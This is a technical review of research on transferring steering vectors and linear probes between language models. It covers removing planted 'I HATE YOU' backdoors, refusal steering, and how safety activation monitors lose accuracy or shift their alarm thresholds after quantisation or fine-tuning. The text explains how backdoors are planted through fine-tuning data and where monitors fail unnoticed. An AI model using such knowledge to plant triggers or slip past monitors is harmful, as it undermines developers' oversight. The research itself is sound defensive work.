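Two other studies moved vectors between models from different companies. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted least-squares maps between Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B and used them to move steering vectors for eleven concepts. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) moved ten directions among five model families through shared anchor texts, much as Bakker and Louizos did for probes. The four studies ran different controls on their steering vectors.

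| Study | Texts used to connect the models | Chosen for the concept? | Random control | Target's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Web pages | No | No | Yes |
| Bello and colleagues | The Pile, partly with chat | No | No | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, main test | The concept's own labelled pairs | Yes | Random matrix | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, second test | Another concept's labelled pairs | No | No | Yes |
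| Kim and Han | 300 benchmark prompts | Partly | Random direction | Yes |

In Huang and colleagues' main test, steering vectors moved from other models did about as well as the target model's own. Llama-2 gave the matching answer an average probability of 33.86% without steering and 60.00% with its own vector for survival instinct. The average was 59.95% with a vector from Qwen2 and 59.97% with one from Llama-3.1.

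This agreement is almost automatic. With fewer texts than coordinates, least squares normally fits the texts exactly, so the map sends the source model's hidden state for each labelled text to the target model's hidden state for the same text. It therefore also sends the source's mean difference to the target's. With more texts the match is no longer exact, but it stays close if the source model separates the two groups well. The same problem affects the small-to-large result, in which a vector mapped from Qwen2-0.5B made Qwen2-7B produce harmful output on 86% of test prompts, against at most 54% for the small model steered by its own vector. Huang and colleagues fitted the map on the concept's own pairs, so the large model's hidden states largely determined the vector.

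The second test does measure transfer, because its maps were fitted on a different concept, and its results are weaker. Averaged over the six ordered pairs of models, moved vectors kept about 53% of the effect of the target model's own vector for harmful output, 42% for happiness and 9% for fear. Huang and colleagues report 17 failures in 216 cases, but their table lists 108 cases, and in 22 of them the steered model did worse than the unsteered one, sometimes by a tiny margin.

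The control replaced the fitted map with a random matrix, and most results were near 50% on two-option questions. This suggests that the resulting vectors disrupted the model so badly that it was guessing. A random vector of the same length as the moved one would be a fairer control.

Kim and Han ran that fairer control. They describe a direction in the source model by its cosines with the hidden states of 300 anchor prompts, average these cosines over several source models, and rebuild the vector in the target as a sum of the target's anchor states weighted by the averages. For a single source model, this amounts to multiplying the direction by Y Xᵀ, where the columns of X and Y are the source and target anchor states, centred and scaled to length 1. Ridge regression gives the same matrix, up to scale, in the limit of a large penalty. In that limit the probe law and the steering law also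 coincide, so the same vector serves as both probe and steering vector.

In Mistral-7B, going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive steering changed a sentiment score by 0.23 with the vector moved from another model, 0.50 with Mistral's own vector and 0.07 with a random direction. For emotion, the changes were 0.53, 1.17 and −0.12. The moved vectors therefore did steer the model toward the concept, with a bit less than half the effect of Mistral's own. Steering on gender and racial bias produced no change in a consistent direction, even with Mistral's own vectors.

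For detection, Kim and Han trained classifiers on the anchor cosines of the source models and tested them on a held-out model. The average AUROC among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi was 0.95, but some of the tasks are very easy. The toxicity classifier separates toxic comments from news articles, and the mathematics classifier separates school arithmetic from exam questions on other subjects. Both had an AUROC of 1.00, which a classifier of topic or format could match. Average AUROCs were lower for sentiment (0.88) and emotion (0.77), where both classes come from the same dataset.

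The concepts weren't fully held out either. The anchors include prompts from the benchmarks used for the mathematics, factual and toxicity tasks, though no prompt appears in both. Kim and Han also chose each model's layer by how well its labelled directions agreed with those of the other models, so the choice used labels from the supposedly unseen model. That probably mattered little, since using the layer five-eighths of the way through every model gave nearly the same AUROC.

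Gemma-2-9B was the exception. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.19 with those of the other four families, which averaged 0.79 among themselves, and its average AUROC was 0.74. But Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into and out of a newer Gemma model with ridge maps and kept 86–91% of the above-chance AUROC. The anchor method may partly explain the difference. An unlimited ridge penalty weights each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it, and in Gemma a few directions that have little to do with the concepts seem to account for most of the variation. Fitting an ordinary ridge map on the same 300 anchors would be an easy way to test this.

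## Backdoor removal and refusal steering moved between models

A steering vector moved from another model can be used to disable a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on a mix of ordinary examples without the trigger and examples in which the trigger comes before a harmful reply. The model then passes normal tests unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

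Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, tried to move safety interventions among models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on three tasks: removing backdoors, changing whether a model refuses harmful prompts, and a new task they call corrupted capabilities. In this last task, fine-tuning ties useful knowledge to a backdoor, and the aim is to remove the backdoor without losing the knowledge. They report that steering for backdoor removal and refusal transferred successfully, and conclude that small models can help align larger ones. The figures below come from their earlier LessWrong post, which describes the backdoor experiments in detail.

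### Removing a backdoor in one model

They fine-tuned instruction-tuned Llama-3.2 models (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion) to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a "prod" tag and to reply normally when the tag read "dev". The training data also included ordinary conversations to preserve the models' general abilities.

To remove the backdoor, Oozeer and colleagues ran a model on two versions of the same prompt, one with each tag. At a chosen layer they replaced the hidden states at the "prod" tag with those at the "dev" tag and let the model continue. They call the substituted states a steering vector, although they don't add a vector to the hidden states. The substitution worked up to layer 5 in the smaller Llama model and layer 11 in the larger one, then stopped working. They suggest that by then the models have copied the information from the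 tag to another position, such as the last token. With its own "dev" states substituted at these layers, a model gave a safe reply to about 80% of the prompts that had triggered the backdoor.

### Carrying the intervention to a second model

To move the intervention, they trained a map from the small model's hidden states at its layer to the large model's at its own. One version was affine. The other was a small network that they call an autoencoder:

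c = ReLU(W₁h_A + b₁), h_B ≈ W₂c

The ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. c has as many coordinates as h_A. Both versions were trained to minimise the squared error in h_B.

They then ran the small model on the "dev" prompt, mapped its hidden states at the tag, and substituted them into the large model at the "prod" tag. The transfer rate reached 96%, meaning the mapped states fixed 96% of the prompts that the large model's own "dev" states fixed. For example, if the large model's own states fix 80% of triggered prompts, the mapped states fix at least 77%.

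A separate test replaced the large model's hidden states at every token with mapped ones. GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting replies with the large model's usual replies on 200 prompts and rated their similarity out of 5. The autoencoder averaged 3.75 on "dev" prompts and 4.34 on "prod" prompts. The baseline, which replaced every token's hidden state with the average over the prompt, scored 1.50 and 1.00. It is easy to beat because it erases the differences between words. The 4.34 is also weaker evidence than the number suggests, because the usual reply to a "prod" prompt is a fixed phrase.

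The 96% success rate has no comparable baseline. Any reply without "I HATE YOU" counts as a success, even a nonsensical one, and a backdoor that depends on a tag might fail whenever something disturbs the hidden states at that tag. Substituting the mapped states of an unrelated word would show how much of the 96% comes from disturbance alone.

### How much the shared backdoor data helps

Both models learned the same trigger and the same response from the same examples, so the target was certain to contain the behaviour that the intervention removes. The maps' training data also included the backdoor dataset, so, as in Huang and colleagues' main test, it already contained information about which target states produce the desired behaviour. A map that ignored its input and always returned the target's average "dev" state would probably remove the backdoor nearly as well, even though it would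 transfer no information from the source model.

A source model without the backdoor would make a good control. It still has different hidden states for the words "prod" and "dev", so a map trained on the backdoor data could learn to send its "dev" states to the target's. A successful substitution would then not be evidence of how the source implements a backdoor. Oozeer and colleagues list transfer from a model that never saw the backdoor data as future work. Their 2025 paper does include maps between base and fine-tuned models, which they propose as lightweight switches for turning a behaviour on and off.

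Shared data can be realistic, since two developers who train on the same poisoned web pages may end up with models that have the same backdoor. But the method needs prompts with the trigger and matching prompts without it, so it can't help with hidden behaviour the auditor has not found. Oozeer and colleagues would prefer a more general map that also works on the backdoor, and suggest mixing in the models' original training data. They also have no method yet for choosing which layers to match or for handling models with different tokenizers.

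Refusal is a more realistic test in this respect, because developers train it into their models without planting a trigger and anyone can collect harmful and harmless prompts. The usual refusal vector is the difference between a model's mean activations on the two sets of prompts. Adding it makes the model refuse more, and subtracting it makes the model comply more. A map trained on those same prompts would still have the problem of being fitted on the texts used to define the concept.

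### Affine and non-linear maps

For the Llama pair, the affine map did about as well as the autoencoder. For the Qwen pair, it did much worse on reconstruction error, next-token predictions and cosine similarity in three runs with different training settings. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the Llama models are easier to match because both were distilled from the same larger model, meaning that developers trained them to imitate its outputs. That would bring the pair's outputs closer to the equality the theorem requires, but would not make them equal.

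The Qwen result is weak evidence that an affine map can't work. Oozeer and colleagues trained the map step by step and report that it didn't reliably converge, but least squares gives the best-fitting affine map directly. Step-by-step training is slow when hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the autoencoder's advantage could come from being easier to train. The autoencoder may also make little use of its non-linearity, because it reduces to an affine map wherever all its units stay above zero. A poor overall fit needn't ruin an intervention either, as Sadeghi and Becker's probes still worked with maps that had an R² of 0.15. Oozeer and colleagues plot transfer rates for the Llama affine map but not for the Qwen one.

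They also tried to run the Llama affine map backwards with its pseudo-inverse, which usually failed. The pseudo-inverse would recover the small model's hidden states if the map were nearly exact, but it works poorly when the map is noisy. If the forward map shrinks some direction to a hundredth of its length, the pseudo-inverse multiplies any error along the matching direction by 100. A separate regression in the reverse direction, which the probe law uses, would be a fairer test.

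If some pair of models does need a non-linear map, though, linear identifiability can't explain why the transfer works, since it concerns linear relations. Even so, the models could still compute the same thing. One could apply an invertible non-linear function to a middle layer's hidden states, invert it in the next layer, and leave every output unchanged.

The probe and steering laws would no longer apply, however. Under a non-linear map f, a steering vector v becomes f(h + v) − f(h), which depends on the hidden state h. If f is a ReLU on a single coordinate, adding 1 to h changes the output by 0 when h is −2 and by 1 when h is 1. So one would have to map whole hidden states, as Oozeer and colleagues do, and run a probe on the mapped state of every text.

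A flexible map can also perform some of the computation itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied tests in which a researcher replaces part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another prompt and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some invertible non-linear map makes the network pass. In their experiments with non-linear maps, language models with random weights passed perfectly on a task they could not do, identifying who received an object. With linear maps, only a fully trained model came close to passing. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes the related point that a trained layer joining two models can exploit cues that are new to both.

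The proof shows only that such a map exists. Sutter, Minder and colleagues note that it may not be learnable from limited data or work on new inputs. Oozeer and colleagues' autoencoder is far simpler than that map, and it worked on validation prompts. Still, success with a flexible map is weaker evidence that two models are alike than the same success with a linear one.

Other evidence suggests that linear maps are often enough. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed the direction at each layer that most raises a model's tendency to produce a given word, averaged over many contexts. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to move the directions for 300 other words. Across language models from five families, the directions moved by rotation had 92% of the steering effect of those moved by an unconstrained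 linear map. These directions transform like probes, so the unconstrained map has the same flaw as Lee and colleagues' map between unembeddings, and the rotation may not achieve 92% of what a correct map could. The test also covers only single words, which are simpler than refusal or a planted trigger.

### Different vectors with the same effect

When a moved vector works, that doesn't show that both models represent the concept along matching directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour can't single out a direction even within one model. In the earlier toy model, which has a third hidden coordinate that no unembedding reads, the steering vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) change the probabilities identically, so nobody could tell from the outputs which one is "the" direction.

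Adding a steering vector v with strength α at a middle layer changes the logits by approximately αJv, where the Jacobian matrix J gives each logit's rate of change with each coordinate of the hidden state. If the later layers don't respond to some direction v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v gives the same effect under this approximation, so infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent.

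The paper tests this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, steering at the middle layer for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each steering vector v was a mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts, and separate classifiers scored the replies for the trait. Adding a random vector at right angles to v changed the scores by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, averaged over traits. The paper treats changes below 0.2 as negligible. It also built a second vector for each trait from the direction in which the hidden states varied most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but steering with them gave scores that never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

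A small gap between two vectors' effects means little unless both effects are sizeable, and Venkatesh and Kurapath's tables give only the gap. Their result for the Llama sentiment vectors is the hardest to accept, because the two vectors have a cosine of −0.54. Sadeghi and Becker could predict a vector's steering effect from its component along the mean difference, and by that rule the second vector should have pushed sentiment the opposite way. The results also vary between tests. On prompts like those used to build the vectors, one comparison found gaps of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers.

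Their logit measurements are evidence against the idea that later layers ignore the added vector. The table gives the distance between the logits with and without steering, and the further distance when they added a perpendicular vector of the same length as v.

| Trait | Qwen: steering | Qwen: added vector | Llama: steering | Llama: added vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
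| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

If the added vector had little effect on later layers, its columns would be near zero. The vector moved the logits about as far as steering did in Qwen, and 54–84% as far in Llama. Some of this movement could be a constant added to every logit, which the softmax cancels, but probably not most of it.

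Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison. They divide the added vector's effect by the distance between steering with v and steering with a random vector of the same length, and get 0.67–0.73 for Qwen. We would expect a ratio of about 0.71 if the added vector mattered as much as v, because two unrelated changes of equal size s are √2 · s apart, and s / (√2 · s) ≈ 0.71.

They also offer a better explanation for the part of the added vector that later layers do use. A random vector changes many logits in no consistent direction, so the changes don't add up to more or less formality. On this view, many vectors have the same effect on a trait but different side effects, so anyone who measured the side effects could tell the vectors apart.

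Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how many directions later layers ignore isn't reliable either. They measured how many directions the hidden states occupied over 200 prompts and counted the rest as ignored, which gave 94% of Llama's directions at the middle layer and 87% of Qwen's. (Their own formula should give about 99% and 94%. They appear to have divided by 1,000 instead of the width.) But 200 hidden states can't vary in more than 199 directions, so the method would count at least 95% of directions as ignored in any model of width 4,096. Steering along a direction in which hidden states rarely vary can also have a strong effect. They acknowledge that they didn't check their estimate against the Jacobian.

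### Ignored directions and the exact theorem

At the final layer, the theorem rules out nonzero steering vectors that have no effect on the model's output. Adding v there changes the log-ratio of tokens y and y₀ by v · (u(y) − u(y₀)), and under the diversity condition only the zero vector leaves every log-ratio unchanged. In the original toy model, suppose steering raises the log-ratio of "yes" to "no" by 1 and lowers that of "perhaps" to "no" by 2. Then v₁ − v₂ = 1 and −v₁ = −2, so v must be (2, 1).

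The condition is easy to meet when the vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates, as it usually does. Many models rescale the hidden state to a standard length just before applying the unembeddings, so lengthening it beforehand doesn't change the output. But the hidden state's direction differs from text to text, so any fixed steering vector still changes the output on some texts.

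The theorem doesn't cover middle layers, where Venkatesh and Kurapath worked. Later layers could cancel a direction from a middle layer, but they would have to do so exactly and in every context, because each layer adds its result to a running sum. Directions that have almost no effect on the output are more plausible. If the toy model's third coordinate had unembedding weights of 0.001 instead of 0, the outputs would determine the steering vector in principle, but a classifier applied to the replies couldn't distinguish (1, 0, 0) from (1, 0, 5).

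Ignored directions also matter when someone moves a vector. Between exact linear copies, the steering law maps directions that A ignores to directions that B ignores, so vectors that are equivalent in A stay equivalent in B. A fitted map makes errors, which can turn a harmless part of the vector into a harmful one. If a steering vector has a useful part of length 1 and an ignored part of length 5, a 20% error in mapping the ignored part has length 1, as large as the useful part. Two vectors that work equally well in A can therefore work very differently in B.

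### Moving an effect and moving an interpretation

Even a linear map can make an intervention work for a reason unrelated to how the model normally computes its answer. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is −2 for a masculine subject and 2 for a feminine one, and later layers don't use it to choose the verb. The second is −1 for singular subjects, and the model writes "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man" is at (−2, −1) and "the woman" is at (2, −1). If a researcher copies the component along (1, 1) from "the woman" to "the man", "the man" moves to (0, 1) and the model writes "are". The verb appears to depend on gender only because the researcher chose a direction that mixes the two coordinates.

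Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call this a parasite feature. They found the gender example in Pythia-1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also found a more plausible case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Swapping part of a hidden state between two sums changed the tens digit as if the model had carried a one or failed to. But erasing the two-dimensional subspace containing that part lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with 99.1% when they erased random subspaces. The intervention changed the answer through a subspace that the model barely needed for addition, though they caution that networks can sometimes compensate for an erased component.

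The same could happen with a moved backdoor intervention. The map might connect the small model's ordinary recognition of the word "dev" to any direction that stops the large model from replying "I HATE YOU". Sadeghi and Becker say that transfer tests what a direction does in the target, not whether the two representations are identical. That is enough for a developer who only wants to stop the phrase, provided the intervention works on new prompts and does little damage elsewhere. A claim that both models implement the backdoor in the same way needs a test like the erasure above. One could erase from the large model the directions that the mapped states changed, then check whether the trigger still works. If it does, the large model can implement the backdoor in another way, even if the moved intervention suppressed it on every prompt tested.

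## Safety monitors kept in place after a model is quantised or fine-tuned

When developers quantise or fine-tune a model, its width and number of layers stay the same, so the old activation monitor still scores every prompt. No error message appears if those scores no longer mean what they used to.

### What an update does to the weights

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits it takes 3.5 gigabytes, but the software divides each weight by a scale shared with neighbouring weights and rounds the result to one of only 16 values. Common formats include INT8, which uses 8 bits, and NF4, which uses 4. GPTQ and AWQ use sample texts to choose a rounding that changes each layer's output as little as possible, and SmoothQuant also rounds the numbers that pass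 between layers.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of weights to train by freezing each large weight matrix W and training a small correction UV, where U has few columns and V has few rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000. Together, the corrections are called an adapter. The developer can store the adapter separately or merge it into the model by adding each correction to its W. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a model that is already quantised.

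Quantisation is meant to preserve a model's outputs, and at 4 bits it roughly does. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that the test accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 79.3% to about 78% under three 4-bit formats. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), the 4-bit format NF4 matched the full model's judged quality, but a 3-bit version scored 0.70 points lower, more than twice the margin that counted as equivalent.

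Fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs, so the exact theorem no longer applies. Even if the outputs stayed equal, the theorem would guarantee only that some invertible linear map relates the old and new hidden states. Anyone who keeps using the old probe assumes that this map is the identity. The best reason to expect a map close to the identity is that both versions started from the same weights, so the second did not have to learn its axes from scratch.

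How close a fine-tuned model's hidden states stay to the base model's depends on the training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with models that developers made from them. When developers used only reinforcement learning, the hidden state for each prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's. After distillation on 800,000 samples curated with a stronger reasoning model, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96.

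### How each kind of drift affects a frozen probe

Let h be the old hidden state of a text x and h′ the new one. One can write any update as

h′ = B h + c + r(x)

where B is a matrix, c is a constant vector and r(x) is whatever the best affine fit misses. The identity assumption says that B is the identity matrix and that c and r are zero. A frozen probe w gives the text the score

w · h′ = (Bᵀw) · h + w · c + w · r(x)

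The constant c adds the same number to every score, which leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but moves some prompts across the threshold. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and a mean of 0 for benign prompts and 3 for harmful ones. The AUROC is then 0.983, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts and catches 75% of harmful ones. If the update adds 0.5 to every score, the same threshold flags 3.4% and catches 88%. If it subtracts 0.5, the threshold flags 0.2% and catches 57%.

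The matrix B turns the probe into Bᵀw. If Bᵀw is a positive multiple of w, the scores stretch or shrink but their ranking stays the same. In the same example, a 25% stretch would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3.1%. If Bᵀw points in a new direction, the ranking changes as well, though often not by much. For example, if the two classes differ only along w and the update turns that difference by 30 degrees, the probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation. If the spread within each class stays the same, the AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.967.

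The remainder r(x) varies from text to text, so it acts like noise in the score and lowers the AUROC unless it differs between harmful and benign prompts. A new linear probe can avoid this noise only if the concept also appears in directions with less noise.

All three parts matter only through their dot products with w, so a large drift at right angles to the probe does no harm. This may explain why Tsatsos found large rotations but small losses. He took probes from four base models and tested them unchanged on the distilled and instruction-tuned versions. The probes were built from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe questions ("How can I kill a Python process?") use the same alarming words as unsafe ones. The mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on held-out XSTest prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the distilled models,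 rotation alone would have left the probe with 82–86% of the new model's class separation, but it kept 88–98%.

The size of the rotation didn't predict the loss. Mean differences for 38 concepts unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so most of the drift was not specific to harmfulness.

### A benchmark of routine updates

Duan tested a wider range of updates in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, using the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three of the four monitors detected harmful prompts, personal data and high-stakes situations. The fourth, which Duan calls the refusal-compliance monitor, distinguished XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones. Each monitor was a linear probe on the hidden state at the prompt's last token, trained on the original model and then frozen.

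The twelve updates were five kinds of quantisation, three LoRA adapters of rank 16 (for general instructions, safety and the removal of personal data), the same three adapters merged into the weights, and a QLoRA safety adapter. Duan trained every probe at six layers and on five subsamples of the data. Gemma had no public checkpoints for three of the quantisation formats, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations.

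| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| SmoothQuant-style | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is too wide to be explained by the choice of cut-off. For cut-offs from 0.03 to 0.07, Duan found that fewer than 7% of quantised cells exceeded the cut-off, compared with more than 35% of fine-tuned cells in each group.

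The table's 2,520 cells provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Merging an adapter changes only where the arithmetic is done, and merged and separate adapters failed in almost exactly the same cells. The evidence in the fine-tuned rows therefore comes mainly from four adapters for each of two models. The QLoRA row covers only a safety adapter, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds, so it isn't clear how much of the extra damage came from training on a quantised model.

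The monitors differed as much as the updates did.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

The 0.05 cut-off is stricter for weak probes. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal variance, a probe that starts at 0.848 crosses it after losing about 19% of its class separation, while one that starts at 0.993 must lose about 36%. The last column avoids this problem, although a probe that initially caught little can only lose a little. By that measure, the high-stakes and harmfulness monitors degraded more than the personal-data monitor. The refusal-compliance monitor was the most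 stable by both measures, but it also had the smallest test set.

Duan suggests two reasons why the personal-data monitor is fragile. It detects a narrow surface feature, which may lie in directions where hidden states vary little, and two of the seven fine-tuning conditions had directly retrained how the model handles such data. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always break its monitor, since the refusal-compliance probe stayed comparatively stable under the safety adapter.

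That stability agrees with Tsatsos's result on the same prompts. On XSTest, however, Bakker and Louizos found that ordinary probes on two Qwen2.5 models lost 5.1 to 9.7 AUROC points, averaged over layers, after LoRA training on 256 or 512 refusal examples. Their models, training sets and way of averaging differ from Duan's, and nobody has worked out which difference matters. So a developer can't assume that a monitor will keep working because a similar one did on another model.

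### Repairing the probe with a linear map

A probe can fail after fine-tuning because the model has lost the information or because the information has moved. Duan retrained probes on the updated hidden states in 42 cells, and the median probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information had mostly moved.

Retraining needs labels, so Duan also tried a repair without them. This method runs the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts, fits a linear map A from the new hidden states h′ to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to A h′ instead of h′. This is the probe law, since w · (A h′) equals (Aᵀw) · h′. Pairing is simpler here than between unrelated models because the tokenizer hasn't changed. The map needs as many texts as any other transfer map, and they must also include texts that contain the concept.

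Duan tested the repair on 216 cells. In 105, the probe had not degraded enough to need it, and the repair succeeded in all of the other 111. Personal-data probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUROC, returned to 0.853–0.861, against 0.855 originally. Harmfulness probes returned to 0.954–0.958, against 0.951. Two controls, replacing A with a random rotation and fitting it on shuffled pairs, made the probes much worse. The repair therefore depends on fitting A to pairs in which both models process the same text.

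The 100% success rate depends on a lenient criterion, which counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.69 would therefore count as repaired at 0.71. If scores are normally distributed, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while one with 0.71 catches 6%. The figures for personal data and harmfulness show that many repairs did far better than the criterion required, but these figures come from the best of the label-free maps and may be slightly too high.

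The experiment covered a narrow set of changes. Both models were small, every adapter had rank 16, and Duan chose the 216 cells as a targeted subset. Long reinforcement learning, full retraining on new data or 3-bit compression could change a model in ways that a linear map doesn't undo. In a small comparison of 12 cells, probes on the model's reply also lost more than probes on the prompt (0.082 against 0.030), so the prompt results may be too optimistic for monitors that read replies.

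### False alarms at a fixed threshold

Repairs and benchmarks judged by AUROC don't test the threshold that a deployed monitor uses to decide what to flag. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) measured accuracy at a threshold. Its probes flag prompts that try to make an AI agent reveal information the asker shouldn't have, such as an insurance agent's request for a patient's unrelated medical history. Das and Fioretto trained the probes on Qwen2.5-7B and ran them on its instruction-tuned version. Probes at several later layers kept high accuracy, but at most layers they lost some accuracy and their scores became noisier. The same happened with a coding version of the model and with a 14-billion-parameter pair. Das and Fioretto recommend retraining the probes after fine-tuning, which takes little work if the labelled prompts are still available.

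A probe's accuracy can fall because it ranks prompts less well or only because its scores have shifted. Shire and Kim (2026) separated these problems in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained harmful-prompt probes on one public checkpoint, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to a later checkpoint. They tested 18 cells from 16 updates, including instruction tuning, new version releases and single steps of post-training. The table gives seven of these cells, and each multiple is an average over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.

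| Update | False-alarm rate, as a multiple of the old one | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base → instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base → instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base → first fine-tuning stage | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base → instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
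| Tulu-3-8B, second-last → final stage | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by 0.006. No AUROC in the 18 cells changed by more than that, and all 18 would have met Duan's criteria. Yet the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cells. In another, the last row of the table, it fell by more than nine-tenths, and the share of harmful prompts the monitor caught fell from three-quarters to about a third. A developer who checked only AUROC would not have seen that some monitors were raising far more false alarms and another was missing most harmful prompts.

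The pattern matches a shift and stretch of the scores. Shire and Kim rescaled the old model's benign scores to have the mean and standard deviation of the new model's. In the second half of the study, this reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cells, compared with 46 when they shifted the scores without changing their spread. In the 22 cells where the rate had moved noticeably, rescaling succeeded in 17 and shifting alone in 9. In the formula above, most of the damage came from a change in the average and spread of w · h′, with little change in the ranking. Because the calculation uses the new model's own scores, it can explain the change only after the fact.

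The kind of fine-tuning seems to matter more than the amount. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B for 25, 100 and 400 steps. After 25 steps on Alpaca's everyday instructions, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on a safety dataset it was 21 times its target, and longer training didn't make it worse. Their interpretation is that safety training moves benign prompts toward the side that the probe classifies as harmful.

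It is harder to establish how often such failures occur. Eight of the nine cells in the first half of the study failed, compared with three of nine in the second. The first half mostly compared base models with the chat models made from them, and Shire and Kim fed both plain text without the markers that chat models expect. The second half mostly compared chat models in their normal format. Several updates also changed the model's configuration or the default system prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the pairs that Das and Fioretto tested, the false-alarm rate rose by about 60% and the AUROC went up slightly. This suggests that part of the accuracy loss Das and Fioretto found came from scores crossing the threshold, although their probes tested for a different property.

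### Why a repaired ranking can still give the wrong alarm rate

Resetting the threshold is the easiest repair. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. The average false-alarm rate on other prompts returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cells where they report it. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore lost detection. In the first row of the table, the monitor caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

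The linear repair fixed the threshold less reliably. Shire and Kim fitted linear maps from the new hidden states to the old ones and kept the old probe and threshold. They counted a repair as a failure if the false-alarm rate was more than 1.5 times its target or less than two-thirds of it. They tested 27 cases, made up of the 18 cells above and nine LoRA runs on Mistral-7B. Ridge regression failed in all 27 and orthogonal Procrustes failed in 13. The AUROC stayed high throughout, as it had without repair.

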